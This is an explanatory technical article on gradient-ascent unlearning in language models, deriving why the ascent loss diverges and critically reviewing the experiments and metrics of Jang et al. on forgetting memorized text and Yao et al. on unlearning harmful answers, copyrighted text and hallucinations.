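# Gradient-ascent unlearning in language models: Jang et al. and Yao et al.

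## Background: training loss and what happens when it is raised

Gradient-ascent unlearning is a method for making a trained language model forget chosen text. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the often billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training text. Gradient ascent adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction, to raise the loss on the chosen text. This requires reversing one sign in the code, and a run takes about as much computation as light fine-tuning (a little further training of a finished model). *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to memorized sequences that might expose private information. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) applied it, together with other terms, to harmful answers,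 copyrighted text and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The method is difficult because the loss behaves very differently when it is raised than when it is lowered.

### The training loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

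p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training compares these probabilities with the token that in fact comes next. For a sequence x_1, …, x_T the loss is

ℓ = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

where x_<t stands for all the tokens before position t. The general name for this loss is cross-entropy. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token at 0.7 adds about 0.36, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6.

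The gradient ∇ℓ gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − λ∇ℓ, where θ is the full set of parameters and the learning rate λ scales the step. Training repeats this update on one batch of text after another.

Papers on unlearning also use perplexity and KL divergence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.7 would have a perplexity of about 1.4, and a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only when p and q are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. Unlearning methods often use it to penalize the altered model when its predictions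 on ordinary text drift from those of the original.

The loss also explains why models memorize. It reaches zero only when the model gives every token probability 1. Grammar and general facts aren't enough to predict a phone number or a random identifier with that certainty, so the model has to store the digits in its parameters. Gradient descent can store more of a passage each time it is repeated in the training data. Jang and colleagues cite earlier findings that fit this explanation. Training text gets easier to extract as models grow, and removing duplicates from the data before training makes extraction harder.

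### The model that never saw the text

In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) define unlearning for language models as eliminating the influence of chosen targets, and the capabilities associated with them, while preserving performance on everything else. Methods usually use a forget set, which holds the text or question-answer pairs the model should forget, and a retain set, which holds data on which its behavior should not change. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) define the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set. Yao and colleagues instead allow it to pair any benign prompts with any responses, and call it normal data. Their forget set need not come from the training data, because each harmful answer in it represents a whole kind of answer.

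In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) call retraining the "undisputed baseline" for unlearning. Retraining means deleting the forget set and training again from the start, so the deleted data cannot influence the new model. Because data order and rounding errors vary randomly between training runs, they define an unlearning procedure as exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as the models that retraining would produce. One can apply that test to the models' weights or, less strictly, to their outputs.

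A model retrained without the forget set still gets some of it right, so gradient ascent can raise the loss too far. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) make this point about image classifiers in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. A network that never saw a hundred particular photographs of a person can still recognize many of them if it learned the face from other photographs, so driving the error on those hundred to 100% overshoots. Similarly, a language model gives a sentence it has never seen a middling loss, because much of the sentence is predictable English. If unlearning pushes the loss much higher, the sentence becomes more noticeable, which Golatkar and colleagues call the "Streisand effect".

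For large language models, it is usually impractical to retrain a model without the forget set to serve as the standard for unlearning. Retraining requires the whole training set and a full training budget, and a provider would have to repeat it for every new deletion request, as Jang and colleagues observe. Liu and colleagues add that without a retrained model, evaluation lacks its benchmark. One workaround is to add the forget set to the model deliberately. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces both the forget and retain sets during fine-tuning, so repeating only that stage with the retain set produces a reference model with little compute. Yao and colleagues do not use the retrained standard. They want answers that deviate as far as possible from the harmful ones, regardless of how a retrained model would have answered.

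### Reversing the step

Gradient ascent keeps the training loss, computes it on the forget set and changes the sign of the update:

θ ← θ + λ∇ℓ

Many unlearning methods minimize a forget term plus a weighted retain term. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes plain gradient ascent as the case where the retain term's weight is zero, so only the forget set affects the parameter updates.

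Gradient-ascent unlearning came to language models from image classification, where Golatkar and colleagues used it as a baseline called Negative Gradient. *Selective Forgetting of Deep Networks at a Finer Level than Samples* (2020), also on image classification, combined a forgetting term with one that approximates the KL divergence from the old network. According to Jang and colleagues, most of that earlier work tried to forget a whole class of images, such as cats or ships. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) credits Jang and colleagues with the first study of gradient ascent for unlearning in large language models.

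Yao and colleagues explain gradient ascent as reverting the change that descent made during training. This is fair as an intuition, since descent raised the probability of the text and ascent lowers it, but ascent does not subtract the original updates. A method called amnesiac unlearning does, and *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) gives its formula. The trainer records every parameter update along with the data that went into it, and later subtracts each update whose batch contained anything from the forget set. This also removes what the model learned from the other examples in those batches. For a large language model, it would also require storing a change to every parameter at every training step.

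Ascent stores nothing. It computes a fresh gradient at the parameters of the finished model, and that is not the gradient from which the model learned the text. Thudi and colleagues work out how much such a shortcut can miss. Writing w for the weights, η for the learning rate and L for the loss, they expand a run of training as

w_t ≈ w_0 − η Σ_i ∇L(w_0, x_i) + further terms

The first sum adds gradients that are all taken at the starting weights, so their order does not matter, and one can cancel an example's share by adding its gradient back. The further terms multiply the curvature of the loss on one example by the accumulated gradients of earlier ones, so the effect of each example depends on its neighbors. Finding every term that involves a given example can take as much computation as training did. Thudi and colleagues therefore cancel only the first sum and treat the rest as a limit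 on how well one can reasonably forget. Their correction uses the gradient at the starting weights, whereas ascent uses the gradient at the final weights, where the model already predicts a memorized text almost perfectly and the gradient has become very small.

### One token, step by step

Why the gradient shrinks, and what happens once ascent gets going, follows from a short derivation. Let y be the target, the token that actually comes next. Its loss is

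ℓ = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_i is p_i, and the first term contributes −1 for the target and nothing for the others. Hence

∇_z ℓ = p − e_y

where e_y is a vector with 1 in the target's place and 0 elsewhere. Ascent adds this vector to the logits. The target's logit falls by 1 − p_y times the step size, and every other logit rises in proportion to the probability its token already has. The falls and rises cancel exactly.

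Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the target. The gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). One ascent step of size 1 on the logits gives new probabilities of about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The likelier of the two rivals gains 0.08 and the other gains 0.03. Further steps of the same size go like this:

| Ascent steps | Target | Likelier rival | Other rival | Push on target logit (1 − p) | Loss |
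|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.06 |

The push more than triples over the five steps. Descent from the same starting point weakens it instead. One step of size 1 raises the target's probability from 0.70 to 0.79 and reduces the push from 0.30 to 0.21, and the push keeps falling toward zero as the probability nears 1. Ordinary training therefore slows down as it succeeds. Ascent only roughly undoes descent, even for a single token. An ascent step from 0.79 lowers the probability only to 0.73, because the push at 0.79 is weaker than the push at 0.70 that raised it.

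*CE-U* (2025) objects that this distributes the effort backwards. A token with a probability of, for example, 0.99 most needs forgetting but gets a push of only 0.01, while a token with a probability near 0 gets a push near the maximum of 1. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry using the whole vector p − e_y. This vector shrinks to zero under descent, but under ascent it approaches e_j − e_y for some other token j, and its length stays bounded away from zero however long the process runs. In the example, it approaches (−1, 1, 0).

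In the last rows of the table, the less likely rival climbs to 0.18 and then falls back to 0.10. Ascent has raised its logit at every step, but the other rival's logit has risen faster. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect: probability taken from the target goes mostly to whichever other output was most likely before the update, and this concentration gets worse as the target becomes less likely. In the example, ascent therefore leaves the model nearly certain of a different token instead of evenly unsure of what comes next. Nobody chose that token, and it may make no sense in context. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also criticizes ascent for slightly raising the logits of tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens in a real vocabulary, when raising those of a few plausible replacements would be enough.

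In a real model, unlike in the example, gradient ascent changes the logits only by changing the parameters, which also produce the logits for every other text. A large update that lowers the probability of one token in the forget set therefore changes predictions elsewhere, and the plain ascent objective has no term that measures the damage. Later researchers measured the resulting collapse and proved theorems about it.

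The loss has no upper limit, because −log p_y grows without bound as p_y approaches zero. One reasonable definition of knowing nothing is guessing evenly among all tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8 per token for a vocabulary of 50,000. Ascent can raise the loss well beyond that. At a loss of 20, the target has a probability of about two in a billion, and the push to raise the loss further is as strong as ever. Gu and colleagues note that the loss can keep rising either because the target's own logit falls or because its competitors' logits rise. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) concludes that the objective contains no incentive to preserve anything of the original model. *BLADE* (2026) proposes a loss with a ceiling, whose push is exactly zero once the model's predictions are uncertain enough.

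Yin and colleagues argue that a good forget loss must keep a strong gradient even after the forgotten text has become unlikely. Losses whose gradient fades for unlikely tokens can leave the text too easy to relearn, they argue, because the retain term then holds its probability above the level of a model that never saw it. Gradient ascent does keep a strong gradient on unlikely tokens, but it diverges.

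A model retrained without the forget set would have some ordinary, finite loss on it. Gradient ascent passes through that value with larger gradients than it started with, and nothing in the formula identifies that value as the place to stop. The user must therefore decide when to stop or add terms that constrain the model. Jang and colleagues used a stopping rule based on a test for when a sequence counts as forgotten, while Yao and colleagues added constraining terms.

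## Jang et al.: extraction tests on memorized text

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", under which they can ask a company to delete their personal data. Even after a company deletes a record from its database, a language model trained on that record may still repeat it. In 2021 the South Korean chatbot Iruda generated people's exact home addresses and bank account numbers, which led to a lawsuit under the country's privacy law.

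The established remedies are to remove private information from the data before training or to train with differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much any single record can affect the model. Both require retraining for each new deletion request. Jang and colleagues estimate that retraining on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, takes about 900 days with cleaned data and about 1,800 days with differential privacy. They instead propose plain gradient ascent on the finished model, which they estimate takes about 0.001 days. This method requires the exact text to be removed, so it suits a specific deletion request better than a search for unknown leaks.

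### When a passage counts as forgotten

An extraction attack gives the model the beginning of a memorized passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Jang and colleagues turn this into a score called extraction likelihood, or EL, which tries every possible starting length:

EL_n(x) = Σ_{t=1}^{T−n} OVERLAP_n(f(x_<t), x_≥t) / (T − n)

Here f(x_<t) is the text the model generates when given the first t − 1 tokens, and x_≥t is the true remainder. OVERLAP_n is the share of n-token sequences in the generated text that also occur in the true remainder. The main experiments use n = 10, so a match requires ten correct tokens in a row. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token.

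Their other score, memorization accuracy (MA), comes from earlier work. It is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point:

MA(x) = Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} 1{argmax p(·|x_<t) = x_t} / (T − 1)

The term in braces counts 1 when the model's likeliest token is the right one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the passage is the six tokens "Write to 12 Elm Road Leeds" and n = 2. The model produces unrelated text when given nothing or only "Write", so the overlap is 0 in both cases. Given "Write to", it continues "14 Elm Road Leeds". Two of the three token pairs in that continuation occur in the true remainder, so the overlap is 2/3. Given "Write to 12", it finishes the address correctly and the overlap is 1. EL_2 is the average of the four overlaps, about 42%. Memorization accuracy covers the first five tokens. The model predicts only "Elm" and "Road" correctly,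 so the score is 40%.

Jang and colleagues count a sequence as forgotten once its EL10 and memorization accuracy are both no higher than the model's averages on text it was not trained on. They computed these averages from 10,000 passages. For their largest model, the averages were 5.53% for EL10 and 34.02% for memorization accuracy.

This rule gives gradient ascent a stopping point, which its formula lacks, but it only roughly approximates a retrained model. A list of email addresses is harder to guess than a paragraph of legal boilerplate, yet both get the same threshold. The rule also sets no lower limit on memorization accuracy, which ended at 3.0% in one run on a single sequence, far below the 34% that the same model averages on unseen text.

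For a group of sequences, the rule compares only the group's average with the threshold. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, found that individual scores can differ widely from this average. They applied ascent to 32 sequences of the same kind until average memorization accuracy reached the threshold of about 33%. Five sequences still scored above 60%, and eight had fallen below 10%.

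Very low scores are also a privacy problem, because an attacker can compare the model's loss on a passage with its loss on slightly altered copies. If the original has a much higher loss, someone has probably removed it. When Bărbulescu and Triantafillou tried this attack on 128 emails from the energy company Enron, its success rose by 50% after ascent. Golatkar and colleagues had described this "Streisand effect" for images. To reduce it, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou apply ascent only to the sequences that are still too well memorized, and choose these again after every pass. With 32 sequences and the largest model, this cut the average number scoring below 15% or above 60% from 11.6 to 2.0.

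### The main experiment

Jang and colleagues used open GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. They drew their forget sets from the 15,000 examples in the Training Data Extraction Challenge, each 200 tokens long. According to the challenge's description on Ecosyste.ms, the organizers chose passages for which GPT-Neo 1.3B reproduces the continuation exactly when given some prefix.

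In the main experiment, the model had to forget 32 randomly drawn sequences at once, and the results are averages over five such draws. Each update used the entire forget set, so one pass over the data was one update. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵. Higher rates made the model forget faster but damaged it substantially, and with lower rates it did not reach the threshold within ten passes.

Jang et al. measured utility on nine classification benchmarks, where the model mostly chooses among given answers, and four dialogue tasks, where it writes a reply. They scored each reply with F1, which combines the precision and recall of its word overlap with a reference reply.

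Jang et al. compared unlearning with two alternatives. The first was OPT, a family of models in the same sizes, trained partly on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The second was differentially private decoding, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and mixes its predictions with a uniform distribution before picking each token.

| Size | Model | EL10 (%) | MA (%) | Classification accuracy (%) | Dialogue F1 |
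|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | GPT-Neo | 30.9 | 77.4 | 43.4 | 9.4 |
| 125M | after ascent | 1.0 | 27.4 | 39.9 | 2.6 |
| 125M | private decoding | 0.0 | 27.4 | – | 7.3 |
| 125M | OPT | 8.6 | 52.9 | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| 1.3B | GPT-Neo | 67.6 | 92.2 | 49.8 | 11.5 |
| 1.3B | after ascent | 1.9 | 30.4 | 49.7 | 8.5 |
| 1.3B | private decoding | 0.0 | 21.4 | – | 7.1 |
| 1.3B | OPT | 23.3 | 67.1 | 50.6 | 12.4 |
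| 2.7B | GPT-Neo | 70.4 | 93.4 | 52.3 | 11.5 |
| 2.7B | after ascent | 1.6 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 11.1 |
| 2.7B | private decoding | 0.0 | 24.2 | – | 6.9 |
| 2.7B | OPT | 25.6 | 69.2 | 52.7 | 12.9 |

In the 2.7B-parameter model, about eleven updates cut EL10 from 70.4% to 1.6% and lowered both utility measures by 0.4 points. In the 125M model, the method took about seventeen updates and severely damaged dialogue performance. Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are "strong unlearners".

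At every model size, EL10 ended far below its threshold of about 5%, while memorization accuracy ended only two or three points below its own. Most runs therefore probably stopped when memorization accuracy fell below its threshold. This would explain why changing n to 5, 20 or 40 made almost no difference to classification accuracy at 1.3B.

In one test attack, the 1.3B model received the first half of a publisher's list of office addresses. It reproduced the rest before gradient ascent but only about 3% of it afterwards, and its new output was partly nonsense ("Level one: Just right. Level two: Great."). When prompted with the opening of an illustrator's blog after ascent, it kept repeating "I've been working on it for a while now".

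Memorized text was much harder to extract from OPT than from the original GPT-Neo, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the removal of duplicates from OPT's training data. But OPT also trained on other text, so the comparison can't isolate that cause. They used OPT because nobody had released the models they wanted to test from the deduplication study. When they stopped gradient ascent as soon as GPT-Neo was harder to extract from than OPT, the 2.7B model needed only 5.4 updates, and its dialogue F1 rose from 11.5 to 12.5.

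Private decoding brought EL10 to zero at every model size, but dialogue F1 fell to about 7, which is worse than gradient ascent at the two larger sizes and far better at 125M. Private decoding also leaves the memorized text in the parameters, so anyone who has the model itself can bypass the protection by decoding normally.

Gradient ascent takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for retraining, even with testing included. Jang and colleagues report that unlearning in the 2.7B model takes 3.5 million times less compute than training OPT, but their own operation counts give that ratio for the 1.3B model and about 4.3 million for the 2.7B one. The 2.7B model processed only about 69,000 tokens during its updates (32 sequences × 200 tokens × 10.8 passes), a count that omits testing. A full EL10 check starts from 190 different points in each sequence, so checking 32 sequences once can require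 generating some 640,000 tokens. *UNDIAL* (2024), a later unlearning paper that reuses the score, calls this computationally demanding and tests only every fortieth starting point.

The choice of test passages limits what we can conclude about privacy from the result. The examples Jang and colleagues print include email headers with names and addresses, but also an open-source license, a Supreme Court notice and a journal's standard acceptance letter. Much of this is boilerplate that probably occurs many times in the Pile, whereas a private person's phone number may occur only once.

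Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, criticize tests that use random forget sets, including those of Jang and colleagues, for measuring only the average case. In one test, they took emails containing phone numbers and replaced only the area codes, using the rarest one in the dataset. Across several datasets and unlearning methods, the versions with rare details leaked at least 20% more in most cases.

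### Larger forget sets and different kinds of text

Forgetting 128 sequences at once damaged every model. For the 2.7B model, average classification accuracy over the five runs fell from 52.3% to 44.4%. Jang and colleagues then split the same 128 sequences into four groups of 32 and applied gradient ascent to one group at a time, moving on when the group reached the forgetting threshold. Average accuracy hardly changed with this sequential method.

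The early groups stayed forgotten, and later ones needed only one or two passes. Jang and colleagues suspect that the sequences resemble one another, so forgetting some helps with the rest. Ascent may instead have made the model worse at this whole kind of text, including passages that nobody was trying to remove. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measured utility only by classification accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model could still hold a conversation after four rounds.

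The kind of text matters as well. For eight of the Pile's domains, the team applied ten passes of ascent to eight sequences at a time, using the 1.3B model and again averaging five draws:

| Domain | EL10 before (%) | EL10 after (%) | Change in classification accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 77.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Software licenses | 75.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Program code | 63.9 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
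| Court opinions (FreeLaw) | 60.4 | 12.1 | −1.1 |
| Books | 70.2 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Web pages | 67.8 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Biomedical papers | 71.8 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| Patent backgrounds | 59.4 | 0.0 | −4.5 |

Jang and colleagues observe that forgetting structured text, such as lists of addresses or code, lowers the model's accuracy less than forgetting ordinary English prose. This is plausible because prose shares most of its words and grammar with the other text the model has to generate. But results vary widely between runs. Accuracy after forgetting patent text ranged from 38.8% to 48.4%, a wider spread than between the best and worst domain averages. Five draws of eight sequences are too few to rank the domains with much confidence.

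### Perplexity, dialogue and single runs

In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Jang and colleagues report "little to no degradation of general language modeling performances for larger LMs". The most direct measure of language modeling is perplexity on ordinary text, which they give only in an appendix:

| Size | Pile, before | Pile, after | Wikitext, before | Wikitext, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
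| 125M | 17.8 | 577.6 | 38.3 | 1,986.1 |
| 1.3B | 11.5 | 15.8 | 18.6 | 26.8 |
| 2.7B | 10.4 | 17.9 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

The smallest model had collapsed. After unlearning 32 passages, the largest model predicted the Pile's validation text about as badly as the original 125M model, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

Jang and colleagues argue that perplexity may be the wrong measure here. They suggest that gradient ascent probably makes the model's predictions more uniform, which necessarily raises perplexity. Because the benchmark scores barely changed, they infer that the model's most likely token mostly stayed the same.

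The larger models give this argument some support. In the 2.7B model, perplexity on the Pile rose by 72%, but dialogue performance held up. In the 1.3B model, perplexity rose by only 38%, yet dialogue F1 fell from 11.5 to 8.5. But that drop is also a reason not to rely on the benchmarks, because classification accuracy in the same model changed by only 0.1 points. A model can still rank a few given answers correctly after it has become worse at writing its own, where each wrong token affects the ones that follow.

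Bărbulescu and Triantafillou reran the experiment and found more damage to dialogue, even at 2.7B. After ascent on 32 sequences, dialogue F1 fell from 11.2 to 8.7, while classification accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.0%. Their experiment wasn't identical, because they used only memorization accuracy to decide when to stop and drew their own sequences, but the contrast between writing and classification appears in both.

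The runs behind these averages also varied widely. With 128 sequences and the 2.7B model, three of the five runs ended with classification accuracy between 48% and 51%, and the other two ended at 38.7% and 34.8%. In the worst run, accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 62.2% to 0.4%. All five runs used the same model size and settings, so the outcome depended heavily on which sequences were drawn.

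The paper's most surprising claim, that unlearning can make a model stronger, is also based on Lambada. Jang and colleagues report gains of 8.0, 10.1 and 7.9 points for the three model sizes, which they describe as extreme cases. Each figure comes from the best single run. Averaged over the five main runs, the 1.3B model gains 4.7 points, the 2.7B model gains 2.3, and the 125M model loses 7.2. At both larger sizes, the run with the highest Lambada score also had the lowest dialogue score of the five, so improvement on one benchmark did not indicate a generally better model. At 1.3B, that run's dialogue F1 was 5.8, about half the original model's.

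Jang and colleagues removed the sentence about substantial improvement from the abstract of the published 2023 version but kept the Lambada figures in the introduction. Saha and Sinha (2025) still repeat the original summary in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, writing that the method does minimal or negligible harm to performance and sometimes brings notable gains.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The threshold depends on which unseen passages they average over, and varying the prefix length imitates an attacker only naively, since a real one might use more complicated methods. They could not compare ascent with a model trained under differential privacy, because nobody had released one and training one would have taken thousands of GPU hours. They also cite work on image models in which unlearning one person's data made other people's data easier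 to expose, and leave to future research whether the same happens in language models.

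## Yao, Xu and Liu: tests of generated answers

Jang and colleagues wanted a model to stop reproducing particular passages. Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent to stop a whole kind of behavior, such as answering harmful questions, and tried to do so using only bad examples. A company can collect bad answers cheaply from user complaints or red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it usually has to pay writers for good answers.

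This choice lowers the standard of success, because bad examples don't show what the model should write instead. Yao and colleagues therefore accept whitespace, random characters or an unrelated sentence as a successful response to a harmful question. They still require the effect to carry over to similar questions outside the forget set, and they want answers to normal questions to stay close to the original model's.

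Yao, Xu and Liu illustrate the case for ascent with a question about how to hurt people, where the model's most likely next words are "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire". Without a good answer to copy, nobody knows which word to make more likely, but ascent can make these three less likely. Because of the squeezing effect, lowering the probability of only one would mostly raise the other two, so the forget set has to cover many bad answers. They also argue that large models have enough capacity to tolerate such a disruptive update, though their pilot experiment gives this argument little support.

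In an early workshop version, Yao, Xu and Liu called their work the first to explore unlearning in large language models. They softened this to "among the first" in later versions. Jang and colleagues had used gradient ascent a year earlier, but they are not in the reference list of the NeurIPS 2024 version.

### The pilot with plain ascent

The pilot applied plain gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, using harmful question-and-answer pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful answers, including a slur when asked for insults for someone with smelly hair. After about 1,000 batches, it answered the same questions with only whitespace.

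The loss was a poor guide, probably because a high loss shows only that the model has stopped predicting the recorded answer, and the next most likely answer to a harmful question is often harmful too. Yao and colleagues concluded that unlearning should continue for three to five times as many batches after the loss becomes abnormally high. Their main runs all lasted 1,000 batches of one or two examples, whereas Jang and colleagues stopped their 2.7B model after about eleven updates.

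By 1,000 batches the model was also failing on normal questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the word "Answer" between hash signs. The NeurIPS version gives two more examples, a row of hash signs and a blank answer. In the first version, from 2023, the other two examples were fluent but false, including a claim that China has over 2,000 million people. These are selected samples, and Yao and colleagues don't report how often normal answers failed in the pilot. They say that preserving normal answers is generally harder than forgetting.

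### Three losses in one update

Their full method therefore adds two terms to ascent:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_fgt − ε₂∇L_rdn − ε₃∇L_nor

The weights ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set the strength of each term. Let L(x, y) be the ordinary loss on answer y to question x, summed over the tokens of the answer only. Yao and colleagues found this much more effective than including the question's tokens. The three losses are

L_fgt = −Σ L(x_fgt, y_fgt)

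L_rdn = Σ (1/|Y|) Σ_{y in Y} L(x_fgt, y)

L_nor = Σ Σ_i KL(p_original ‖ p_current)

The first, with its minus sign, is gradient ascent on the unwanted answer.

The second, the random-mismatch loss, trains the model to answer a harmful question with unrelated answers from a set Y, which can come from the normal data. A model can stop giving a bad answer either by losing that answer or by losing the ability to write at all. Training on grammatical sentences, even irrelevant ones, should make the model less likely to lose its ability to write.

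Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the mismatch loss. Write g for the gradient of the loss on the unwanted answer, g_r for the gradient on a random answer, and λ for the step size. A small step that uses both raises the unwanted answer's loss by about

λ‖g‖² − λ g·g_r

Ascent alone gives only the first part, which almost vanishes when g is small. If g_r points roughly the opposite way from g, the second part adds to the increase and shrinks more slowly than the first as g gets smaller. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.007 and 0.003, where the first is unwanted and the third begins the random answer. With gradients taken with respect to the logits, the first part is about 0.00016λ and the second is about 0.013λ, roughly 80 times larger.

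This works neatly only where both answers follow the same preceding text, as at the first word. In general, Yao and colleagues can only hope that a randomly chosen answer will sometimes push the model in the right direction. Small gradients are also mainly a problem for memorized text, and the harmful answers may not be memorized.

The third loss, the retain term, is a KL divergence computed at each token of a normal answer, with the original model first. It is large wherever the original model gave a token substantial probability and the current model no longer does. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training on the normal answers preserved performance less well. Such training rewards only the answers in the dataset, whereas the KL term also preserves other answers the original model might have written.

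The normal data should have the same format as the forget set. If the forget set is questions and answers but the normal data is book text, the model can learn to produce nonsense after anything that looks like a question. It would then appear to have unlearned harmful answers without distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones. Yao and colleagues use TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, for question-and-answer forget sets, and BookCorpus, a collection of books, for Harry Potter.

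### Results in three applications

Yao and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. For Llama 2 they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters.

In the first application, a moderation model classified answers to questions from PKU-SafeRLHF as harmful or not. It had been trained on the same dataset, so Yao and colleagues expect it to be accurate. They sampled 200 questions from the forget set, 200 similar questions outside it and 200 normal ones.

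For the copyright test, they first fine-tuned each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to ensure that its training data included the text. They then prompted it with 200 characters from the book and used BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, to compare the next 200 characters it generated with the original. A completion that scored above a set threshold counted as a leak.

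The hallucination test used false answers from the HaluEval dataset. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was 10% more similar to the false reference answer than to the correct one.

The table gives results on the forget set. "Bad outputs" means harmful answers, leaks or hallucinations, depending on the application. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the generated text. The percentages and diversity scores are the same in the 2023 and NeurIPS versions.

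| Application | Model | Bad outputs, original (%) | Ascent + KL (%) | With mismatch (%) | Diversity, original | Ascent + KL | With mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | OPT-1.3B | 47 | 1 | 6 | 0.787 | 0.118 | 0.832 |
| Harmful answers | OPT-2.7B | 52.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.823 | 0.206 | 0.275 |
| Harmful answers | Llama 2 7B | 54 | 2 | 1 | 0.355 | 0.953 | 0.240 |
| Harry Potter | OPT-1.3B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.828 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
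| Harry Potter | OPT-2.7B | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0.819 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Harry Potter | Llama 2 7B | 81 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Hallucination | OPT-1.3B | 58.5 | 11 | 15 | 0.852 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Hallucination | OPT-2.7B | 60 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 0.846 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Hallucination | Llama 2 7B | 49.5 | 13 | 11.5 | 0.435 | 0.035 | 0.009 |

The effect carried over to similar prompts outside the forget set. With ascent and the KL term, 1% to 4% of answers to unseen harmful questions were harmful, and none of the unseen Harry Potter prompts produced a leak.

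Yao and colleagues label the middle results "GA" and describe them as plain gradient ascent, meaning that they switched off the mismatch loss. Their appendix shows that they kept the KL term, with a weight of 1 or 0.5. In the harmful-answer run on Llama 2, its weight was twenty times that of the ascent term. The pilot, which ruined the model's normal answers, is therefore the only test of gradient ascent alone.

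*Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, by Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2024), applied the same three-loss method to the two OPT models, again for 1,000 batches of two. Harmful answers fell from 32% to 8% in the 1.3B model and from 41% to 11% in the 2.7B model. The closest results in the original study are the 6% and 3% with mismatch. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different judges; Arora and colleagues trained theirs on toxic internet comments. They also fine-tuned the models on *The Lord of the Rings* and then unlearned it, which reduced similarity to the book from about 0.7 to almost zero. They don't report diversity, so it's unclear from their figures whether the models still wrote readable text.

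### Blank answers and the success measures

A blank answer passes all three tests because it isn't harmful, doesn't quote Harry Potter and doesn't resemble a false answer more than a true one. Most of the unlearned models' output was close to blank. Yao and colleagues mark a model's fluency as "not meaningful" when more than 80% of its text repeats a single character. On the forget sets, 16 of the 18 unlearning runs received that mark.

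The diversity scores make the two exceptions look better than they are. Llama 2 after ascent scored 0.953 on harmful questions, well above the original model, but in the sample outputs that Yao and colleagues printed in February 2024, it mostly produced strings such as "textttextttext". The score may be high because a long string without spaces counts as a single distinct word. The other exception, OPT-1.3B with mismatch, scored 0.832, but of its 14 printed answers to harmful questions, ten are blank and two are a single word.

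Yao and colleagues infer from the results on unseen questions that the models forgot the concept of harmful behavior. The models may instead have learned to give empty or meaningless output after questions of a certain style. One printed test question in the harmful category is how to reduce the risk of being struck by lightning. The original Llama 2 generated advice against standing under a tall tree. After unlearning, one version produced a "texttt" string and the other produced whitespace.

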